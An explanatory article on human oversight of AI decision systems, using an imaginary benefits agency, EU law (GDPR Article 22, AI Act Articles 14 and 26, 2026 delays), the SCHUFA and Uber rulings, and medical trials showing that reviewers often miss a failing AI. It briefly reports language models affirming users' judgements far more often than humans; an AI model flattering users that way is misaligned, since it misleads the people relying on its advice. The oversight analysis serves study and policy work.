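# Human-in-the-loop control and independent observers in the oversight of AI systems

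## Two ways to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system and stepping in when it errs or threatens to cause harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity, in which an organisation must assign particular people to the job, train them, and enable them to both monitor the system and intervene. European law requires such oversight for high-risk systems. AI agents are programs that carry out many-step tasks largely on their own, and their developers often have them ask the user for approval along the way.

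The usual safeguard is a *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve an AI system's individual decisions or actions before they take effect. Critics object that this person normally works for the *operator*, the organisation that builds or runs the system, and so is part of the operation being overseen. They want an *external observer*, a person, body or device that monitors the system and does not answer to its operator. Much of the disagreement is about practical details, which are easiest to see in an example.

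### A benefits agency

Suppose a public agency pays a monthly benefit to people on low incomes. It buys a model that reads each application, compares it with tax and bank records, and recommends whether to pay.

Real agencies do something close to this. South Africa launched its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 and relied on an automated system to vet applicants. The High Court later found that system unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government's appeal was still waiting for a hearing in August 2026. In the United States, Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have invested in AI to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems.

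The imaginary agency could have a caseworker approve every decision. When the system recommends a refusal, the caseworker sees the recommendation on screen with a score and a few reasons, then reads the file. The letter goes out only after the caseworker clicks "approve".

Alternatively, the system can send the letters automatically while a supervisor monitors the refusal rate in each district, the number of appeals, and a list of odd cases. The supervisor handles almost no claims personally but can reverse a decision or switch the system off.

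Parliament could instead set up an inspectorate with its own staff and budget, and require the agency to send it every decision along with the records behind it. Inspectors would test samples, hear complaints and publish what they find. The statute might also let them order a halt. A country can use all three arrangements together.

### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it. People use the metaphor loosely, and Baum and Laux (2026) try to replace it with a causal test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Under their test, a person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person *on the loop* watches a system that produces decisions by default, and can prevent, change or override them but does not have to approve each one.

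Changing one software setting can move a person from in the loop to on the loop. Suppose the agency holds each refusal letter for a day, then posts it unless the caseworker objects. The caseworker still reads the same files, but the letter no longer needs their approval to go out. Baum and Laux find this shift between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it.

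Oversight also differs in whether a person can act before a decision takes effect. Baum and Laux call it synchronous if the person can and asynchronous if not. A supervisor at a live dashboard provides synchronous oversight, since the supervisor can stop a letter before it leaves. An analyst who reads the week's logs on Friday is too late to help Tuesday's claimant, but can get the system's settings changed for the next one. If the agency holds all its letters until the Friday review, that review is synchronous too, despite the delay. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory mode, in which someone sets limits in advance, such as never letting the model refuse a claimant with a newborn, and revises them based on what the system does.

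Anticipatory control is close to what people usually mean by a *human over the loop*, someone who sets the system's purpose and limits and decides whether to use it, without handling or watching individual claims. In the example, that would be the agency's director or a minister. These terms are not settled. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human in command", a label from a 2019 European Union text, for people with ultimate authority over a system, and reserves the on-the-loop role for low-risk systems. Baum and Laux tie neither role to a level of risk, and think an attentive supervisor may protect people better than a caseworker who approves everything by reflex.

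Some of the confusion about the term "human in the loop" comes from its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to three fields. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. A single click by a caseworker can serve all three purposes.

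Researchers disagree about whether the caseworker counts as an overseer. Mitchell and colleagues treat approval as a common form of human oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for someone on the loop who has the preparation and power to reduce risk, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them. On their account, approving a claim is a step in making the decision. The caseworker can also be an overseer, but must do more than approve claims to fill that role.

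The word "external" also has two senses here. Baum and Laux describe the human on the loop as external to the chain of events that produces a decision. The agency's supervisor is external in that sense, though still employed by the agency. Critics of internal review use "external observer" to mean someone who does not answer to the operator. Such an observer could have any of several roles. A statute could require the inspectorate to sign off every refusal, which would put it in the loop, or let inspectors watch the process and halt it, which would put them on the loop. It could also give them no power beyond publishing a report.

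### Who employs the overseer, and what the check runs on

*Structural separation* means that those who monitor a system are distinct from those who run it. Organisational separation concerns who hires, pays and can dismiss the overseer. Technical separation concerns whether the check runs on different hardware, software or models from the system it checks. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) holds that self-governance by AI companies is incoherent, and objects that oversight now runs on the same computing base as the model and under the authority of the same company. Either kind of separation can exist without the other, so the benefits agency could have both, either one alone, or neither.

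| | The check relies on the agency's system | The check runs on separate technology |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency employs the overseer** | A supervisor reads the dashboard built into the claims software | An internal audit team recalculates claims with software it wrote itself |
| **An outside body employs the overseer** | Inspectors log in to the agency's dashboard | Inspectors rerun claims on their own computers with their own model |

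Inspectors who log in to the agency's dashboard work for a separate employer but rely on the agency's instruments. If a bug drops a whole category of refusals from the display, the supervisor and the inspectors both miss them. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables both a system and the check on it. The internal audit team might catch the same bug in an afternoon, but would then have to report it to the director who runs the project and would be embarrassed by the bug.

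Technical separation is also a matter of degree. An inspectorate that has its own computers but licenses the same model as the agency it oversees may well repeat the agency's mistakes.

### Legitimacy

Even if the model is accurate, a rejected claimant may still want to know what right the agency had to decide this way. Power has *legitimacy* when someone holds and uses it rightfully, not merely when it works well or people accept it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) counts the allocation of social welfare among the ways organisations use AI to exercise power over people, and sets three standards for such power, which he shortens to "who", "how" and "what".

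"Who" concerns rightful authorisation. A statute may empower the agency to decide claims, but it less clearly empowers a software company to choose the score at which a claim fails. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, assume that powers already authorised through a legitimate process need no fresh authorisation. But automation often brings in new parties or changes what existing ones can do, and they think each such change needs fresh authorisation. They doubt that consent can provide it where the stakes are high, because a person who needs the benefit has no other agency to turn to. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives people equal influence over the decisions that govern them.

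"How" covers procedure. The agency should treat like cases alike, give reasons the claimant can understand, and let the claimant contest the outcome. Officials who persistently misuse the system should face review and possible dismissal. "What" covers ends and results: whether the money reaches the people who qualify, and how often the system refuses someone it should have paid.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a good result on one standard does not make up for a bad one on another. Their example is a friend who is bad with money. Someone else might invest the friend's savings far better, but that gives them no right to take over the account. Other philosophers disagree, and hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. The terminology also varies. Stone and Mittelstadt use "legitimacy" only for the "who" question, while Engel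 (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that political scientists speak of input, throughput and output legitimacy, which correspond roughly to authorisation, procedure and results.

Public acceptance, by contrast, is a fact about what people believe, and a survey can measure it. Claimants may trust an agency that never had the legal power to automate. They may think a procedure fair when nobody read the file, or assume the refusals are accurate because nobody has published the errors. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all seemed reputable until their misconduct came out. Acceptance can also be too low, since, as Engel observes, the public may not hear about good government.

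Engel also describes the human in the loop as the classic response to people's aversion to algorithms. A reviewer who only reassures claimants raises acceptance without changing authorisation, procedure or results. An inspectorate's seal on the letterhead could have the same effect.

### The point in dispute

The disagreement is over whether a reviewer inside the operation provides enough authorisation, fair procedure and acceptable results, or whether achieving these requires an observer outside the operator's control.

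The case for the inside reviewer is that the caseworker acts under the agency's statutory powers, knows the files, and can stop a wrongful refusal before anyone misses the rent. Those who want an outside observer answer that the caseworker's employer chose the model, designed the screen and set the workload, so the caseworker is poorly placed to find fault with the scheme as a whole. But the inspectorate needs authorisation just as the agency does, may see only what the agency sends, and may arrive months after the harm.

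Several positions lie between these. Baum and Laux see conflicts of interest where one person both runs and oversees a process, but accept that sometimes nobody else can do the front-line job. They would keep that person and add a structurally independent overseer at a higher level to review patterns across many decisions or compliance with the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that an agency that proposes human review as a safeguard should have to produce evidence that the review improves outcomes, and that the public should have a say in whether the agency adopts the algorithm at all.

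### Independence, access, authority and speed

An overseer's job title is a poor guide to what they can accomplish. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for effective oversight, including access to the right information, the permission and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. Four measures cover most of these preconditions, as well as whom the overseer depends on.

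*Independence* is the degree to which an overseer's appointment, pay, tools and errors do not depend on the operator or its system. Financial dependence is the obvious kind. Under a recent US law, most states with food-assistance payment error rates of at least 6 percent will eventually have to cover part of the cost of the benefits (5, 10 or 15 percent, according to Blake). The national error rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. An overseer on a state's payroll therefore works for an employer with a financial stake in the error rate. Dependence of errors is harder to spot. Baum and Laux propose testing whether the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. A caseworker who learned what a suspicious claim looks like from years of reading the model's scores might not pass this test, even if honest and well paid.

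*Access* is what the overseer can see: outputs, logs, the model's internal workings, documents, staff. The caseworker sees one file in detail but never the pattern across files, while the supervisor sees the pattern but not the detail. The inspectors' access depends on the statute and on how willingly the agency complies. Information that arrives late or in fragments can be nearly useless.

*Authority* is what the overseer can do with a finding: advise, publish, delay, block or shut down. (Lazar uses "proper authority" differently, to mean the rightful authorisation of whoever holds power.) The caseworker can block one refusal but probably cannot suspend the model. An inspectorate that can only publish depends on a minister, a court or a newspaper to act on its findings.

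*Speed* is how soon the overseer can notice a problem and act, compared with how soon the harm occurs. If a system refuses someone a benefit, the harm may not occur until their rent is due, which leaves time for a person to read the file. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car braking in an emergency. No human can correct that decision as it happens, so people can only adjust the braking thresholds beforehand.

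## European law on human review of automated decisions

If the imaginary benefits agency were in the European Union, two laws would affect its caseworker. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of certain AI systems to design them for human oversight. Under both laws, the reviewer normally works for the organisation that uses the system. Outside regulators also have a role, but for most systems it begins only after the system has gone on sale.

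### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

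The human intervention comes from "the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A claimant who asks for it therefore deals with one of the agency's own employees. Anyone who wants an outsider's judgement has to complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends which students a university should admit. Article 22 does not apply if an employee makes the final decision, and critics fear that a university could avoid it by having an employee rubber-stamp every recommendation. Guidance from the EU's data protection regulators requires oversight to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". Two sets of rulings in 2023 gave that requirement some force.

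### SCHUFA and the credit score

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

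That argument would have left OQ with very little protection. If the score was only a preparatory step, SCHUFA owed her no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might have owed her one, but lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. A credit agency whose scores are used this way can produce them only under one of the three exceptions, with the safeguards that exception requires.

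The Court looked at how closely the outcome followed the score, not at what any loan officer had read or thought. By the same reasoning, if the agency's caseworkers refuse nearly everyone the model recommends refusing, their clicks are weak evidence that a human is deciding. A high rate of agreement could also mean that the model is usually right. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a model and a reviewer inside one agency.

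OQ was able to complain to an outside overseer, the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse. She did so in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court ruled in December 2023, more than five years after she complained, and only answered questions of interpretation that the German court needed to settle before deciding her case.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

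In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at the reviewers when it ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber explained that software flagged possible fraud and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's findings. As described, this was a stronger check than the benefits agency's single caseworker.

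The court still found that the process was fully automated for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court found no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the finding that the reviews, which the lower court had accepted, were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

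The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought it plausible that a human had really intervened. Genuine human involvement can therefore help the operator in court, since Article 22 does not cover a decision in which a person took a real part, even if the decision was wrong.

Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, brought a linked case over matters including its "fraud probability score" and how it allocated journeys. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how both companies' algorithms worked. It did not accept trade secrecy as a reason for Uber to withhold everything. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for being slow to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according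 to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers systems that recommend decisions as well as those that make them, so having a person sign off on decisions does not exempt a system. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and AI in regulated products tied to Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls the developer of a system its provider (the software company in the running example) and the organisation that uses it the deployer (the benefits agency).

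The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build a measure into the product, such as a screen that shows the records behind each score, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check on unusual claims.

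Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
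- intervene in its operation or stop it, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

These requirements cover what the system must make possible. A provider could satisfy them with a clear screen, a warning about over-reliance and a working override button, even if the caseworkers who use the system never press the button. The clause on automation bias is particularly modest because it covers only awareness, and people can know about a bias and still have it. Paragraph 4 also does not require anyone to approve individual decisions, so a supervisor on the loop could meet it.

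During the drafting of the AI Act, there was an argument about whether people should always make the final decision. Laux describes aircraft in which the automation can overrule the pilot, because the manufacturer judged that safer. The European Parliament proposed adding that people should not interfere with a system where this would increase the risk or harm performance, but the final text has no such exception.

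Paragraph 5 is stricter and does put people in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from a camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But the two can work for the same employer and look at the same image. EU or national law can also waive the rule where it considers two checks disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

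### The deployer chooses the overseer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources for this purpose. A benefits agency that deploys an AI system therefore chooses and pays the caseworker who oversees it, and decides how many files the caseworker reads in a day.

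Article 26 of the AI Act does not require the overseer to be independent of the deployer, and it does not bar the deployer from punishing an overseer who stops the system too often. By contrast, the GDPR forbids organisations to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job, which is to check how the organisation handles personal data.

The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform both the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. This duty could be effective because the deployer can stop the system the same day, but it relies on the deployer to report its own problems.

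### Dates after the 2026 amendments

As of December 2026, none of these oversight duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

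A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A benefits agency that installed its software in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 14 applied. Until then, a claimant would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

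The same regulation softened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent and trained. That requirement remains, but does not yet apply.

### Checks by outside bodies

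Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. A notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a national authority, can carry out this check. For most uses in Annex III, though, Article 43 leaves the assessment to the provider, under a procedure called internal control. The company that sold the benefits software would itself decide whether caseworkers could oversee it effectively.

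A provider can conclude that its system, though listed in Annex III, is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must then document its reasoning, which regulators can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose providers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must examine their technical documentation and quality management. Providers can normally choose the notified body, but a public regulator takes that role when the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority. For AI in regulated products, the assessment follows the existing law for that product. The 2026 amendments clarify that where that law lets a manufacturer rely on standards, adding an AI safety component does not by itself require an outside assessor.

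The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of the Annex III list. When deciding, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

*Market surveillance authorities*, the public regulators that enforce product rules, take over supervision of a system after it goes on sale. Member states had until 2 August 2026 to establish them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office has the same role for some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines, and have a system withdrawn or recalled.

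These regulators come closest to the imaginary inspectorate. The company neither appoints nor pays them, and their authority extends well beyond a single refused claim. However, they are likely to be slow. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under its supervision, the Office has up to four months to reply whether it will. Someone wrongly refused a monthly benefit by such a system could miss four payments in that time.

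### Criticism of the human reviewer

Critics of the Act doubt that human overseers can do the job it gives them. Green's survey of human oversight policies, cited in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) as counting more than forty, concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the functions these policies give them. They accept bad algorithmic advice, reject good advice, and judge the accuracy of predictions poorly. Laux cautions that researchers still dispute how strong the evidence for such biases is. Green also worries that human review gives agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty algorithms.

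He therefore demands that agencies prove the value of human review before they adopt an algorithm. This would shift the burden of proof to the agencies, since critics currently have to show that the review fails. The Amsterdam judges similarly expected Uber to explain what its reviewers contributed, but by then the drivers had already lost their income. Article 14 applies earlier in the process but requires less, since a provider must make oversight possible but need not show that the deployer's staff will catch errors.

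No agreed test exists for such evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes the difficulty of deciding when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. If agencies had to meet Green's standard tomorrow, many could not, and some useful systems would be delayed. That delay seems reasonable when a decision affects whether someone can pay the rent, but it is harder to defend for a tool that only sorts incoming post.

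Crootof and her colleagues attribute the mistake to a way of thinking they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a human because humans are good at what the algorithm does badly. But the combination has problems that neither part has alone. For example, a caseworker's judgement can come to depend on the model's scores.

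Crootof and her two colleagues disagree about how far to trust algorithms, and take no joint position on whether a human or a machine should decide. They advise regulating the whole arrangement, including the technology, the workload and the organisation, much as regulators do with railways and nuclear reactors. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate such systems. They also advise lawmakers to specify what the human is for. A reviewer might be there to correct errors, give reasons, treat the claimant with respect, slow the process down or take responsibility, and these jobs need different people and conditions. Uber described its risk team as if it were there to correct errors, but in three drivers' cases it could not show that the team had gathered anything from the driver, who was the person most likely to point out an error.

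Laux criticised the drafts for requiring oversight to be effective without much guidance on how to make it so. The final text has much the same weakness. Laux expects overseers to fail through incompetence and bad incentives, and borrows a remedy from democratic theory. Democracies place checks on officials because officials may be incompetent or self-serving, and citizens can trust the system more because of those checks. Laux calls this *institutionalised distrust* and proposes six principles for applying it to the overseers of AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

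In the benefits agency, that might mean reviewers write down their reasons, serve fixed terms and decide hard cases in pairs. The office that reviews refusals would have no say over buying the model. Claimants could challenge a review in court, and the agency would publish how often its reviewers overruled the system. European law already includes a two-person rule for biometrics and a right to contest automated decisions, but nothing like a fixed term for caseworkers. Most of these measures would work without moving the reviewer to another employer, so Laux's approach is a middle way between trusting the inside reviewer and replacing that person with an outside one.

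### Repairing oversight from within

Article 26 reflects a more hopeful view, that reviewers fail because they are badly prepared or powerless, and that training, authority and support can fix this. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that working relationships matter too. She accepts that human oversight has been unreliable, but objects to treating it as a matter between one person and one machine, because research on radiology, policing, trading and law suggests that professionals develop expertise through dealings with others. On this view, a caseworker's ability to spot a bad recommendation depends partly on contact with claimants, developers, and colleagues who argue about difficult files.

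AI can weaken those ties, because a score presented with high confidence gives a caseworker less reason to consult a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. She worries that professionals who get used to such agreement will become less tolerant of criticism from each other.

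The Uber case gives some support to Banks's point about claimants, because the interview persuaded the court that a human had taken a real part in the fourth driver's case. But Banks has not tested her theory of oversight, and it is not yet known how many wrongful refusals more discussion would prevent. She also agrees that professional users reviewing outputs on their own have repeatedly failed to prevent bias, and that the system's design and governance need attention as well.

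Closer contact with developers can also make caseworkers less independent, which matters more to those who want an outside observer. A caseworker who helps a developer choose the data and adjust the model will understand the system much better than one who sees only a score. But that caseworker may find it harder to report that the design is wrong, having helped to create it.

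## A trial of physicians working with an unreliable AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomised trial of Green's claim that people mostly cannot catch an algorithm's mistakes. The researchers gave physicians an AI that got steadily worse and recorded whether they noticed and whether they corrected it.

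### Forty heart sounds

The 48 participants were German-speaking volunteers: 11 experienced doctors, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students, though the paper calls them all physicians. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a display of the sound on screen, and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI recommended an answer for each recording. Participants could replay a recording as often as they liked and overrule the AI on any case.

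The researchers told every participant that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI was correct on nine in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

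Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to commit to an answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Researchers had proposed this technique, called *cognitive forcing*, as a remedy for over-reliance on AI. The initial answers also showed how well this group did without the AI.

| Block | AI alone | Physicians with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
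| 2 | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians alone |
| 3 | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians alone |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3%, still worse than physicians alone |

When the AI was good, physicians using it were less accurate than the AI alone. When it was bad, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than they would have been without it. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings do not explain the decline in their accuracy with the AI. In the last block, a physician who realised that every recommendation was wrong could have scored 100 percent by reversing them all, and random guessing would have scored about 50 percent.

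Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. More experienced participants did no better.

### Why judging first did not help

Cognitive forcing was expected to improve accuracy, but overall it did not. In the last block, participants who made their own judgment first scored 52 percent, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied widely within each group, so another sample might not show the same difference.

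Schlicker and colleagues suggest an explanation based on confidence. Participants who judged first had become less confident in their initial answers by the third block, while their trust in the AI dropped clearly only in the fourth. The researchers describe this finding as exploratory.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the researchers had told the physicians. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time, the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the AI is right about six times out of seven, so the physician should usually defer. The number of disagreements was the clue that the 96 percent figure was wrong. This physician should expect about two in every ten cases, but would see five in the third block and eight in the fourth. To notice this, the physician would have to count disagreements across cases, but the task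 only required a verdict on each one.

The participants who judged first would pass Baum and Laux's test of independence, since they reached their answers without the AI. They also had no employer with a stake in the AI, yet they still gave up correct answers. An outside inspector who saw the same screen, one case at a time, might do no better.

Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The trial took place in a laboratory and covered a single diagnostic subtask, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. The AI's performance declined quickly and always in the same order, whereas real faults may be subtle or come and go. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the mismatched displays in the last block from the effect of the wrong recommendations. They expect fatigue and time pressure to make the job harder in a real clinic.

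### The Swedish mammography trial

Radiologists in southern Sweden had much better results with an AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, radiologists worked with an AI, and a single radiologist read most scans.

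Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 cancers found between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's target of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

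Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe software that gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one read each of the rest. The software could also mark suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or above, but radiologists first read these scans without the marks. They could take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

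In this task, a mark on the scan showed the radiologist where to look, whereas physicians in the heart-sound trial who saw the label "abnormal" could check it only against the whole recording. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) proposes that AI helps most when the task is bounded and the AI's output is easy to check. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis because no trial has tested it directly.

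Feedback also differed. The heart-sound procedure had no step at which participants learned the right answer. In Sweden, the unit that read the scans also did the follow-up tests on women it recalled, so it could find out about false alarms. Missed cancers took longer to appear, up to about two years. Most of the radiologists also read at least 5,000 scans a year, so they had far more experience of the task than a typical heart-sound participant.

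The Swedish workflow also had a check above the individual reader, based on results across thousands of cases, that could have stopped the trial. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers compared the AI group's detection rate with a safety minimum of 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, so the trial continued.

Results also depend on the rule for combining human and machine judgements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that using AI to sort scans by risk kept detection steady and cut recalls by 11 percent. When AI replaced one of the two readers, detection also held steady on average, but in some studies recalls rose by as much as 90 percent. The largest increases came where a woman was recalled if either the AI or the human reader found her scan suspicious.

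The Swedish trial did not test whether radiologists can catch a failing AI, because no one deliberately made the AI fail. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so we cannot tell how much the radiologists improved on the software. The trial is strong evidence for giving radiologists this tool, but much weaker evidence that they are a safeguard against its failures.

### Automation bias

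Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook something the machine missed. One cause is that people let the machine's output replace their own search for evidence. Another is anchoring, in which an early answer affects how they interpret later evidence.

Incorrect AI suggestions can also mislead radiologists reading mammograms. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent. Real systems err far less often than this simulated one did, so these figures are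 not an estimate of the harm in an ordinary clinic.

In a small eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, ten British screening readers working unaided caught a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag. With the AI, they caught a median of only 39 percent. Similarly, a benefits caseworker may give a file with no warning on it less attention than they would have before the agency bought the software.

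Training may not be enough to correct automation bias. In another trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them erroneous advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But the result raises doubts about the AI Act's clause on awareness of the bias.

Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians believed it came from an AI or a human expert. The damage also varies a lot. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, the AI would have to be wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases before it lowered overall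 accuracy.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on an AI for long enough may also become worse at the task itself. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. Sánchez reports that in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of unaided procedures. In the three months after, when they used AI for only some procedures, the rate in unaided procedures was 22.4 percent.

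The study was not randomised, and the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Johan Hulleman, a researcher at Manchester University, told Michigan Public (2025) that three months seemed a very short time to lose a skill that took 26 years to build.

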